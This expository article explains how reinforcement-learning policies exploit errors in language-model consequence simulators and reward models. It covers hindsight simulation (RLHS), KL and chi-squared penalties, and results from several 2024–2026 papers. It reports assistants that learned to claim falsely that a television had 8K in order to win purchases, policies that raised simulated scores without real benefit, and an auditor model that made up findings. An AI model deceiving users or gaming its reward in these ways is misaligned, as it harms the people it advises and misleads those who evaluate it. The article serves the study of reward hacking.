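# How reinforcement-learning policies exploit errors in language-model consequence simulators

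## Training a language model on simulated consequences

A language model is a neural network that writes text piece by piece, assigning a probability to every possible next piece. Developers first train it to imitate existing text and then usually train it again on feedback. In this second stage, the model produces an output, a person or another program scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In the best-known feedback method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use people's ratings of past outputs to train a *reward model*, which then scores new outputs in place of people. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) therefore treats the reward model as the environment in which the language model learns.

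The quality of many outputs, however, depends on their consequences. Advice about a purchase is good if the purchase turns out well, and a command typed into a computer is good if the machine ends up in the right state. Waiting for the real result can be slow, harmful or very expensive. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated the cost of using real results to train a model to propose machine-learning experiments. A typical training run would need 25,600 proposals, and carrying them all out, at about 45 processor-hours each, would cost over $16 million. A language model can guess the result of each proposal for a tiny fraction of the cost of carrying it out.

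Some training methods score a language model's outputs by their predicted consequences. The model being trained is the *policy*, which assigns a probability to each possible output. A second language model, the *consequence simulator*, predicts what would happen if someone acted on the output. The *simulated reward* is the training score computed from these predictions. The *true outcome* is what would actually happen, measured on the scale the reward should track.

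### One episode with a shopping assistant

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a simulated marketplace in *RLHS*. A customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution (a very fine picture), and the shop stocks three sets. Set A costs $1,860 and has 8K. Set B costs $1,010 and has no resolution listed. Set C costs $1,438 and has 8K. The assistant, which is the policy, has these details in its prompt, but the customer has to ask for them.

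1. The assistant answers. A truthful answer recommends C, the cheapest set known to have 8K. One trained version of the assistant instead asserted that B had 8K too, and recommended B on price.
2. A *simulated user*, a language model in the role of the customer, reads the answer and picks one of four actions: buy A, buy B, buy C or buy nothing. After the false answer it bought B.
3. The simulator predicts what the purchase brings, in this case whether the delivered television has 8K.
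4. An *evaluator*, here again a language model playing the customer, rates the service from 1 (very dissatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied).
5. The rating becomes the simulated reward, and training adjusts the policy.

A *rollout* is one simulated course of events, from the answer through the purchase to its result. The simulator samples its text, as the policy does, so a second rollout from the same answer can go differently.

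Liang and colleagues used one model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, as customer, simulator and evaluator, and trained smaller Llama models as assistants. The evaluator compared the customer's conversations with the assistants of two competing shops, and 10,000 of these comparisons per task provided the training signal. They used the 1-to-5 rating to measure satisfaction.

Step 3 is optional. Without it, the evaluator rates the conversation immediately, knowing only what the assistant said. Including it gives *hindsight simulation*, in which the evaluator sees simulated consequences before rating. In this marketplace, hindsight simulation made the trained assistants considerably more truthful.

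The marketplace also has a score for the customer's true outcome, which training never uses. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys a set that fails the requirement scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the lowest price of any adequate set divided by the price paid, so C scores 1 and A scores 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77.

### How scores change the policy

Reinforcement learning uses scores to update the policy. In the recipe in *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025), the policy produces a group of outputs for the same prompt, and training compares each score with the group's average. If four answers to the television question score 5, 4, 2 and 1, the average is 3, so training raises the probability of the first two answers and lowers that of the last two, with a stronger push for scores further from the average. (The recipe also divides by the spread of the scores and caps the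 size of each step.) Over thousands of prompts, these updates can move the policy far from the starting model, so many versions subtract a *KL penalty*. Training then maximizes $\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$, the average reward minus $\beta$ times a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved. For a single output, the penalty is $\beta$ times the logarithm of its current probability divided by its starting probability, so an answer that has become ten times as likely has a penalty of about $2.3\beta$. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy near its starting point, but some recipes, including the one in *Bottom-up Policy Optimization*, set $\beta$ to zero. With or without the penalty, the update uses only the numerical reward, so a false answer that scores 5 is reinforced as strongly as a true answer that scores 5.

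### What the simulator predicts

In the television episode, "consequences" covers three predictions: what the person does (buys B), what the world does (delivers a set without 8K) and how the person rates the result. Any one of these can be wrong while the others are right. Liang and colleagues formalize the first two separately, with one model for human behavior and another for how the world responds. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models as simulators, similarly distinguishes simulating an external environment from simulating a human user.

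Researchers can often check predictions about the world by running the real thing. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) did this for 400 steps in 167 small software environments. Language models were given the current state of the environment and the code of the tool in use, then asked to predict the message the tool would return and the changes it would make to stored data. When nothing in the data had to change, the models almost always got the data right. When three to six entries had to change, DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the seven models tested, still produced the exact message 76.5% of the time but the exact new state only 8.5% of the time. Exact matching is a harsh standard, and the models ran without extended reasoning. The results still show that a simulated tool can return the right success message while its record of what happened is wrong, and an agent in training would see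 only the message.

Predictions about what people do are harder to check. Li and colleagues point out that users are erratic and leave much of what they want unsaid, while ordinary assistant models are too cooperative when simulating users.

Ratings are harder still, because the person may never voice them. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who notices that an answer is incomplete and rephrases the request without complaining. The researchers trained simulated users to write a private assessment, including a rating from 1 to 5, before each new message. The conversations in the training data came from real people, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred the ratings by reading each conversation. A simulator trained on these labels therefore predicts another model's estimate of a person's satisfaction.

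### Where training uses such predictions

Giving advice is the use most similar to the television example. Besides the marketplace, Liang and colleagues trained assistants that recommend restaurants and online courses. In each case, the value of the advice depends on what the person does with it, so the training loop needs all three predictions.

A larger body of work trains assistants and agents in conversation with simulated users. (An agent is a language model that acts over many steps, for instance by calling software tools.) *UserRL* (2025) offers a set of standard practice environments for such training. In *MIMESIS* (2026), a frozen simulator writes the user's next message, but task rewards determine the score for the finished conversation. *MIMESIS* also turns the simulated user's thoughts and reactions into coaching notes on individual responses, and uses these notes to supervise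 the agent during training. A flaw in the simulator can therefore reach the agent through the notes as well as through the situations it meets. Naous and colleagues instead used the simulator's predicted rating as the reward, averaged over the turns of the conversation. This removed the need for a separate judge model and cut the computation by more than half, and the resulting assistants did at least as well on an outside test. However, the user's reactions and the reward for them then both come from one small model.

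In simulated software environments, the language model replaces a computer. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained models to predict what a terminal, website, phone or software tool would return, such as the error message from a Python script or the checkout screen after a tap on "Buy Now". The team then expanded a small pool of real task records into about 4,000 simulated environments for OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform for everyday digital work such as scheduling and sorting email. An agent practiced there for up to 50 turns per task, and an automatic check compared the outcome of each task with a written list of expected conditions. The environment exists only as the simulator's text, so if the simulator wrongly describes a file as saved, the check could count it as saved.

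Evaluating a proposed machine-learning experiment requires only a numerical prediction about the world. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 records of real experiments and asked language models to predict how much an untried change would improve a system. Across five settings, the average rank correlation between predicted and measured gains was 0.51 without records in the prompt and 0.77 with records from the same setting (1 would be a perfect ordering). These predictions are useful but leave plenty of room for error. Lin and colleagues turned this kind of prediction into a reward. Their policy writes eight proposals for each research situation, a frozen model with real records in its prompt predicts each proposal's gain, and training favors proposals whose predicted gain is above the group's average. The training objective caps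 the size of each step but has no KL penalty.

### Simulator exploitation and two cases that resemble it

*Simulator exploitation* is a rise in simulated reward without a matching rise in true outcome, because training favors outputs the simulator overrates. One can measure it by subtracting the average true outcome of the policy's current outputs from their average simulated reward, with both on the same scale. The difference is the *overestimation*. The damage comes from overrating some outputs more than others. A constant overestimation is fairly harmless because, if the simulator adds one point to every answer, comparing each answer with the group's average cancels the extra point.

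Suppose the simulator's prompt contains the whole conversation, including the policy's false statement that set B has 8K, so the simulator predicts that the delivered television has 8K. The evaluator gives a 5, although the true outcome is −1, and training makes the false statement more common. The policy only has to make the statement occasionally and receive a high score when it does, even if it has no model of the simulator and no aim of deceiving it.

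Lin and colleagues recorded a case that involved no persuasion. Their simulator predicted that one change to the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights) of NanoChat, a small open-source language model, would bring a normalized gain of 0.7 to 1.25. The real result was a loss of 1.46. In a run where the simulator never received that result, the change's share of the policy's training proposals for NanoChat rose from 30% to 79%.

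Random simulator errors slow learning down but don't reward the assistant for distorting its answers. For example, a simulator might get the delivered TV's resolution wrong in one rollout out of ten, whatever the assistant said, and an evaluator might give 5 for 8K and 1 for anything less. Recommending a TV that has 8K then earns 4.6 on average, and recommending one that lacks it earns 1.4. The errors narrow the gap from 4 points to 3.2, but the 8K TV still scores higher, and the assistant can't make a favorable error more likely by changing its wording. Liang and colleagues rely on this argument when they say that inaccuracies independent of the assistant's output give it no incentive to distort. The argument holds only if the error is drawn afresh in every rollout. If an error returns whenever a particular phrase appears, training can favor that phrase, even if the errors look patternless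 across phrases.

In the other case, the simulator correctly predicts that a person will be misled. When the evaluator in the marketplace rated conversations immediately, one assistant reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average true outcome of −0.71. The simulated customer was probably fairly accurate, even though this result resembles simulator exploitation. Liang and colleagues put ten of their scenarios to real people, 30 for each, and the simulated customer's actions matched the majority's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, but it suggests that real shoppers would also have believed the assistant, bought the television and left satisfied. The fault is that training rewards acceptance when the goal is benefit, and a more accurate simulated customer would not fix it.

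A single false sentence can both persuade the customer and corrupt the simulator's prediction about the television. One way to separate these effects is to imagine replacing the simulator with real customers and real televisions, while keeping the scoring rule and the timing of the rating the same. If the false sentence still earns a high score, the scoring rule is at fault. Any drop in the score is the part that came from the simulator's error.

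## Theory: why training finds the simulator's errors

For any output, let $R$ be its simulated reward, averaged over many rollouts, and $V$ its true outcome on the same scale. Averaged over everything the policy currently writes,

$$\mathbb{E}[V] = \mathbb{E}[R] + \mathbb{E}[V - R].$$

This identity follows from arithmetic, so it holds for any simulator, however accurate. Lin and colleagues use it for their research proposals, with the predicted gain as $R$ and the measured gain as $V$. Training raises $\mathbb{E}[R]$ because $R$ is the only number the update uses. Training never measures $V - R$, which would require acting on the output and waiting for the result.

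So a rise in $\mathbb{E}[R]$ can come from better outputs or from bigger errors. The mix depends on what the errors look like.

### The best of 100 outputs

Suppose first that the simulator's error, $e = R - V$, is independent of an output's true outcome, $V$. The policy writes 100 outputs, and both their true outcomes and their errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The simulated rewards, $R$, have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 normal draws lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring output has a simulated reward of about 3.5. Half the variance in $R$ comes from $e$, so on average half of that score is error and the output's true outcome is about 1.8.

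This simulator is unbiased, since its errors average zero over the 100 outputs. The overestimation of 1.8 comes entirely from choosing the output with the highest score. Choosing this way still helps, because a random output would be worth 0 on average and even a perfect simulator would only raise that to 2.5. Choosing from more outputs increases both the true outcome and the overestimation. The best of 10,000 outputs scores about 5.4 and is worth 2.7. A less accurate simulator gives higher scores but worse true outcomes. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2, the best of 100 outputs scores 5.6 and is worth only 1.1.

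Only errors that recur in every rollout matter here. Averaging $n$ rollouts divides the variance of the random error by $n$ but does not change the recurring error.

### A phrase that adds to the score

Training a policy differs from picking single outputs because a policy learns habits that carry over across prompts. If "you can buy this with complete confidence" raises the simulated reward wherever it appears, training reinforces the same habit on thousands of prompts, and the simulator's errors on those prompts are no longer independent.

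A KL penalty slows the habit down, and one can calculate by how much. The penalized objective is $\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$. At its maximum, shifting a little probability from one output to another gains nothing, so $R(y) - \beta \log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{start}}(y)\big)$ must be the same for every output $y$. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

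where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The new probability is proportional to the old one times $e^{R/\beta}$.

Suppose the reassuring phrase appears in 1% of the starting policy's answers, adds 0.3 to the simulated reward and has no effect on the true outcome. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of the phrase grow by a factor of $e^{3}$, about 20, from 1:99 to roughly 1:5, so it ends up in about 17% of answers. With $\beta = 0.05$, the factor is $e^{6}$, about 403, and the phrase ends up in about 80% of answers. At that point the phrase has raised the average simulated reward by 0.24 without changing the true outcome, so the overestimation has grown by the same amount.

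This calculation doesn't use the true outcome. If the phrase lowered the customer's true outcome by 0.5 each time, it would still reach 80%, and the average true outcome would fall by 0.4. A real improvement that started at 1% and added 0.3 would spread just as fast.

Even a phrase that is very rare before training can come to appear in most of the policy's outputs. Its probability passes 50% once $\beta$ drops below the phrase's bonus divided by the logarithm of the starting odds against it. That threshold is 0.065 for a phrase that starts at 1% and 0.022 for one that starts at one in a million, so a phrase 10,000 times rarer needs a $\beta$ only three times smaller.

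The same formula shows when further training starts to do harm. As $\beta$ shrinks, the average true outcome changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[V]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}(V, R) = \mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Cov}(V, e),$$

with everything computed over the current policy's outputs. If errors are unrelated to quality, the covariance of $V$ and $e$ is zero and the true outcome keeps rising. It falls once the most overrated outputs are also bad enough for that covariance to outweigh the variance of $V$. This can easily happen late in training. By then the policy may write outputs of similar real quality, which leaves little variance in $V$, and most of the remaining differences in score are errors.

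### Three ways for wording to raise the score

Wording can change what the simulator treats as fact, as when the false statement about set B leads to a simulated delivery with 8K. A milder problem is that wording can affect how the simulator interprets the policy's proposed actions. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to write plans for operating under regulations in SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated institutions. A language model read each plan, listed its actions, predicted the resulting state and computed a score. Human annotators checked 64 of these readings, with two people checking each one. They accepted every reading that listed no actions and about 86% of those that listed some. Because the score depends on the listed actions, the readings they didn't accept were all of plans that could earn points, but the check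 doesn't show that the misreadings favored the policy.

Wording can also change what the simulated user does without changing the facts. For example, "Stock is low, so I'd order today" may be true, but if it makes the simulated customer buy at once when a real customer would compare prices, the policy gains from the simulator's wrong prediction of how people behave.

Finally, the rating can go up while every predicted event stays the same. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden behaviors. When they rewarded each investigation on its own score, the auditor learned to make up alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. Their setup has no consequence simulator, but an evaluator in hindsight simulation has the same problem if the record it reads includes the policy's own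 account of how well things went.

### Early steps and long rollouts

A rollout is sampled one step at a time, each step conditional on the text so far, so a phrase that changes an early step also affects the steps after it. Suppose the simulated customer asks about the resolution in 60% of rollouts and buys immediately in the other 40%. Customers who ask learn that the set lacks 8K and give an average rating of 2. For those who buy immediately, the simulator describes a satisfactory delivery and the rating is 5, so the overall average is 3.2. If the remark about low stock cuts the share who ask to 30%, the overall average rises to 4.1, although the average rating within each group is unchanged. Someone checking only the later steps would find the simulator no less accurate than before.

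*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies whether a simulator can be good enough to rule this out in environments with finitely many states and actions. It calls a simulator exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the simulator but lower in reality. The paper proves that, on any continuous range of policies, every simulator is exploitable unless its scores rank all the policies exactly as their true values do (leaving aside cases where every policy scores the same). The proof uses small adjustments to a policy. If the adjustments that raise the simulated value also raise the true value everywhere in the range, the two rankings agree. Otherwise, some small adjustment raises the simulated value and lowers the true one. Considering only near-optimal policies does not remove the problem.

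Such a wrongly ranked pair may differ by a hair, though, and training may never go near it. The paper therefore also asks when the simulator can't get a ranking badly wrong. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest error the simulator makes in the probability of any next event. No two policies can then have their order reversed by more than $\varepsilon$ on both sides as long as the horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count, is at most

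$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 1$ this simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. A simulator that is never off by more than 1% is safe for 11 steps, and 101 steps would require errors a hundred times smaller. A horizon of 50, the number of turns the Qwen Team allowed its OpenClaw agents, would require errors below about 0.04%, or about 0.5% if one tolerates reversals of up to 10 points. These figures assume errors placed as badly as possible, and real errors may do much less damage. Still, the simulated software tools in *EnvSimBench* were far less accurate than this.

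### Agents that exploited learned simulators of games

Control engineers and roboticists met this problem long before language models. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* traces talk of "exploiting" a learned model back to a 1996 control paper. The best-known case is in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 rounds of random play in a scenario of the video game Doom where monsters throw fireballs at the player, and trained a neural network to predict what happens next. They then trained a small controller entirely inside the network's predictions, scoring it by how many time steps it survived, up to 2,100. In early runs the controller found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, or that made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber then varied the simulator's *temperature*,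 which sets how random its predictions are. At the lowest setting, 0.1, the simulated monsters never fired whatever the controller did, so there was nothing to learn. The controller survived 2,086 steps in simulation but only 193 in the real game, slightly worse than random play at 210. At 1.0 it survived 1,145 steps in simulation and 868 in the real game. At 1.15 it survived 918 and 1,092, so the real game was easier than the simulation. At 1.3 the simulation was too hard to learn much from, and the real score dropped to 753.

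Simulated users show a similar pattern. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained tool-using agents with a language model playing the user, then tested them with a different model, GPT-4.1, as the user. Agents trained with a nearly deterministic user improved on this test at first and then got worse, but the decline did not show in their training reward. Agents trained with a more random user did not decline in this way. Randomness makes an exploit less reliable, because a phrase that works on one sampled user may fail on the next, but it can't remove an error that every sampled user shares.

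### Why the policy needs no knowledge of the simulator

Ha and Schmidhuber's controller had 1,088 parameters, and the search that set them only compared total scores. A controller that small contains no model of the network whose errors it exploits. It did, however, receive the simulator's internal state as an input, which a language model in training usually does not. Ha and Schmidhuber thought this access made exploits easier to find.

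SocioHack is closer to the usual situation, because the policy saw the regulations and the scoring criteria but not the rules by which the simulator turned actions into results. To test whether the policy model could predict the simulator's scores anyway, Liu and colleagues collected 441 pairs of plans written for the same prompt, one that had earned points and one that hadn't. They asked the model which plan would score higher, presenting each pair in both orders. It was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance, and mostly chose whichever plan came first. Reinforcement learning still raised the scores. In a social-media environment, it reached about 25 times the best score found by repeated prompting.

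Liu and colleagues take the poor guessing as evidence that the policy had found loopholes in the regulations and hadn't merely exploited the simulator's preferences. That inference is weak, because training can select strategies that suit those preferences without any foresight. A better argument for their conclusion is that, on the 32 historical rule sets, about 91% of the strategies found by training matched loopholes that regulators later closed.

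A phrase needs only occasional use and a higher score to spread. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this with a formula borrowed from population genetics. In each batch, the weight of a behavior grows in proportion to the share of outputs that contain it times their average advantage over the alternatives. Together, these two quantities predicted how behaviors changed during training better than the starting share alone. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls the result "rich-get-richer". At equal advantage, a phrase in half of all outputs is reinforced fifty times as strongly as a phrase in 1%. Exploitation can therefore stay almost invisible for a long time and then spread quickly. The overrated NanoChat optimizer change in Lin and colleagues' run had no slow phase because it was already common at the start.

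By the same reasoning, exploitation should sometimes fail to appear, most obviously when the policy never writes the phrase. In a run with 25,600 outputs, a phrase with a probability of one in a million has about a 2.5% chance of appearing at all. Without an example, there is nothing to reinforce, so training may never reach the best possible policy, which is the one the KL formula describes. This protection weakens if training makes related wording more common, because the phrase then becomes more likely too.

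Honest outputs can also gain more than exploits. Suppose the earlier example also includes a real improvement that starts at 1% of answers and raises the simulated reward by 0.6, and that no answer can contain both the improvement and the phrase. With $\beta = 0.05$, the phrase then ends at about 0.2% of answers, instead of the 80% it would have reached on its own. This drop depends on the two being incompatible. For example, inventing a feature for set B competes with recommending set C, because the assistant can recommend only one television. But a sentence of reassurance can go at the end of any recommendation, good or bad. If its bonus is the same wherever it appears, it reaches 80% no matter how much the recommendations improve.

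### When a KL penalty protects, and when it fails

With small and frequent errors, then, a KL penalty slows exploitation without preventing it. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a set of theorems about what happens when errors are rare and enormous instead. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. The paper is about reward models, for which earlier experiments had found that true performance eventually falls as the policy moves away from its starting point. But the theorems require only that the score equal the true outcome plus an error, so they also apply to simulated rewards.

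The reassuring theorem covers errors that are independent of the true outcome and *light-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error larger than $x$ falls at least exponentially as $x$ grows, as it does for a normal distribution. If the true outcome is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, its value under the best penalized policy grows without bound as $\beta$ shrinks. With the normal distributions from the best-of-100 example, the optimum at $\beta = 0.5$ has a simulated reward of 4 and a true outcome of 2, so half the apparent gain is error. Halving $\beta$ doubles both values.

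The probability of *heavy-tailed* errors falls more slowly than any exponential as their size grows, and the penalty does not stop a policy from exploiting them. Kwa and colleagues take the outputs whose error exceeds some large $t$ and raise their combined probability to $1/t$, which adds at least about 1 to the average reward. Suppose these outputs start with a combined probability of $1/t^2$, which is a heavy tail. For $t = 1{,}000$, the policy has to write them once in a thousand times instead of once in a million, and the KL divergence (the quantity that $\beta$ multiplies) is about 0.006. The divergence approaches zero as $t$ grows. If the starting probability is $e^{-t}$ instead, a light tail, the same change gives a divergence of about 1, and increasing $t$ does not reduce it. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can therefore earn an arbitrarily high simulated reward while staying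 arbitrarily close to its starting point and doing no more good than it did before training.

The theorem shows that such policies exist but not that training finds them, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of random or model-written texts, then searching for texts with extreme scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. The highest-scoring text the search found was so improbable that a policy writing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03.

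A score with fixed limits can't be heavy-tailed. This applies to the 1-to-5 ratings in the marketplace and to Lin and colleagues' predicted gains, which they cut off at 6 units in either direction. But limits don't remove the reassuring phrase's bonus of 0.3, which is small enough to fit within any of these scales. The phrase also violates the independence assumption if it makes outcomes worse. For the simulators described so far, modest, repeatable errors like this one seem more dangerous than heavy tails.

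Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proved a guarantee that doesn't require independence. They assume only that simulated reward and true outcome have some positive correlation $r$ on the starting policy's behavior. If $\Delta V$ and $\Delta R$ are the changes since the start and $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_R$ the starting standard deviations, then

$$\frac{\Delta V}{\sigma_V} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta R}{\sigma_R} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

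where $\chi^2$ is the new policy's average of (new probability ÷ starting probability) − 1. This measure of distance rises much more steeply than KL divergence when a rare output becomes common.

The phrase is a good test of the bound. If true outcomes start with a standard deviation of 1 and the phrase is the simulator's only error, then $r$ is about 0.9996. The simulator would look nearly perfect to anyone who checked it on the starting policy's outputs, yet the phrase can spread to 80%. If the policy has changed only in how often it uses the phrase, the two terms in the bracket cancel exactly. The bound then guarantees that the true outcome hasn't fallen, and in this case it is unchanged.

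Laidlaw and colleagues turn the bound into a penalty, a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. In this example, a multiplier just above 0.03 keeps the phrase at 1%, because the penalty for any increase exceeds the gain in simulated reward. A KL penalty always allows some increase, and even $\beta = 1$ lifts the phrase to 1.3%. Setting the multiplier correctly requires knowing $r$, and therefore some true outcomes. Like KL, the $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ penalty also doesn't distinguish real gains from simulator errors, so it would equally hold back a habit that started at 1% and whose gain of 0.3 was real. A penalty on the simulator's uncertainty would at least target the errors themselves.

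Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on flawed rewards in five settings. In one, they trained a language model on a small reward model's scores and used a larger reward model's scores as the true reward. Training without a penalty lowered the true reward from 16.4 to 9.2. Training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.8, and training with the $\chi^2$ penalty raised it to 16.9. For single responses, then, the choice between the two penalties made little difference.

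The choice of penalty mattered a great deal in a simulation of diabetes care, where the policy gives insulin over many steps and the flawed reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the probabilities of individual actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far out of the healthy range. The starting policy's true reward was −72.6 (in thousands), and training without a penalty lowered it to −599. With a KL penalty on individual actions, the best result was −73.4, no better than the starting policy. A $\chi^2$ penalty on the situations the policy reached and its actions in them raised the true reward to −47.6.

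## The case that simulated hindsight removes the incentive

A penalty on how far the policy moves limits real improvements along with exploits. Liang and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), instead changes what the simulator receives. They argue that if the simulator never reads what the assistant wrote, its mistakes can't depend on the assistant's wording, so training won't reward wording that triggers them.

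Liang and colleagues developed RLHS to fix a problem with ordinary RLHF. An evaluator who rates advice immediately after a conversation has to guess how the advice will turn out, and the advice itself influences the guess. Training on such ratings produced what they call *positive illusion*, in which the assistant invents or exaggerates good points and omits or plays down bad ones.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

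Let $s$ be the state of the world when the conversation ends, including what each television can really do. Let $z$ be the customer's state of mind at that moment, including what the customer now believes about the televisions. The customer then acts, the world responds, and a course of events $\tau$ follows. Its *hindsight value* adds up how good each step was for the customer:

$$U(\tau) = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t).$$

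$r(s_t, a_t)$ is the customer's reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. $EU(s,z)$ is the average of $U(\tau)$ over everything that could follow from $s$ and $z$.

A customer who rates the conversation immediately doesn't know $s$ and has to rely on beliefs about it. The *foresight value* is the average under those beliefs, $b$:

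$$U_{\text{fore}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big].$$

The *expected hindsight value* takes the state from the simulator's distribution, $P_W$:

$$U_{\text{hind}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}\big[EU(s,z)\big].$$

Both formulas include the customer's state of mind because it determines what the customer buys. In the foresight value, it also determines what the customer seems to get from the purchase, and Liang and colleagues want to remove this second influence.

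In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer wants 8K resolution and none of the three televisions has it. The assistant trained on immediate feedback claimed that two of them did. Suppose the customer is now 95% sure of this and buys one of the two. If a set that meets the requirement is worth 1 and one that doesn't is worth −1, the foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. After a truthful answer the customer buys nothing, which is worth 0, so immediate feedback favors the false answer by 0.9. A simulator with the correct resolutions gives the purchase −1, so hindsight favors the truthful answer by 1. The assistant trained with hindsight told the customer that no set had 8K.

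### The independence condition

The simulator's facts were correct in that example, but the argument about independent errors matters most when they are wrong. Liang and colleagues suggest securing independence by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. The simulator then predicts the delivery from the customer's action, such as "buys B", and whatever information it has been given about the shop. A false statement about B's resolution in the conversation therefore can't introduce an error into that prediction.

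In the final version, published in the *Findings* of the ACL conference in July 2026, Liang and colleagues state that their result holds even when the simulated outcomes come from the AI's own model of the world. If that is right, even an inaccurate simulator can keep an assistant honest, as long as developers isolate the simulator from what the assistant writes.

### What the theorem bounds

The paper's theorem is about something else, the cost of stopping a simulation early. Suppose the simulation runs for $N$ steps after the conversation and ignores everything later. Liang and colleagues show that the difference in value between two policies then changes by at most

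$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma},$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest possible rewards for one step. The proof adds up the most that the missing steps could contribute. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is about 6.3 after 10 steps and 0.09 after 50.

The theorem extends this bound to an evaluator who compares two courses of events and is more likely to pick the better one the more the two differ in value. If the evaluator would pick the better course 73% of the time after seeing everything (the logistic function of a difference of 1), then after seeing 50 steps they would pick it between 71% and 75% of the time. With enough hindsight, this percentage gets arbitrarily close to what it would be with full knowledge.

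In the theorem, however, the short simulation and the full course of events follow the same rules for how the world responds. In the first version of the paper, Liang and colleagues used the rules of the real environment. The later version uses a simulator's rules instead, but the theorem still has no term for the simulator's error. If the simulator's $N$-step value for any policy can be off by up to $\varepsilon$, the comparison between two policies can be off by a further $2\varepsilon$. Simulating more steps doesn't reduce this additional error and may increase it, since errors can build up over a long rollout.

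In the marketplace, the customer's whole outcome comes from one purchase, so ending the simulation after the delivery omits none of that outcome, and $\varepsilon$ is the only error left. The theorem is correct, but it has little bearing on whether an inaccurate simulator would have been safe in the paper's own experiments.

### Results with simulated customers

Liang and colleagues tested RLHS on shopping, restaurant and online-course advice, using settings built the same way. The marketplace has ten product categories with eight attributes each. A product's description lists each attribute as present or absent, or leaves it unspecified, which allows 6,561 descriptions per category. Prices are high, middle or low. The scenario generator draws a description and a price band for each product and gives the customer one absolute requirement, often with a preference for the cheapest product that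 meets it.

The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, each trained by two methods. In *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), the assistant writes new answers during training and a reward model scores them. In *direct preference optimization* (DPO), the assistant learns from a fixed set of answer pairs without a reward model. Both methods used preferences from the simulated customer's comparisons between shops.

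The evaluator received either limited information about what followed, as a real customer would (*partial hindsight*), or all of it (*oracle hindsight*). The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B trained with PPO, with ratings and true outcomes both on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Feedback during training | Average rating | Average true outcome | Rating minus outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 | 1.68 |
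| Partial hindsight, 70B simulator | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Partial hindsight, assistant's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Oracle hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.07 |

Ratings rose during training with both kinds of feedback, but true outcomes rose only with partial hindsight and fell with immediate feedback. Results with DPO were similar, with a true outcome of −0.51 and a rating of 0.95 after immediate feedback, compared with 0.18 and 0.35 after partial hindsight. PPO did more damage than DPO when feedback was immediate, probably because the assistant keeps writing new answers during PPO training and can therefore exploit a faulty score further.

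An average of 0.18 isn't high, given that a customer who never buys anything scores 0. The best possible average is below 1, because in some scenarios no product meets the requirement and the right advice is to buy nothing. Still, hindsight training here mainly stopped the assistant from talking customers into bad purchases. Complete information about the other products added only 0.06.

The effect extended weakly to tasks outside the training settings. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can tell if a text contains made-up content, Llama-3-8B got 57% of the question-answering items right before this training, 50% after training on immediate feedback, and 58% after hindsight training. Guessing between the two possible answers would get about half right, so the test mostly shows that immediate feedback eliminated the model's small ability to do the task.

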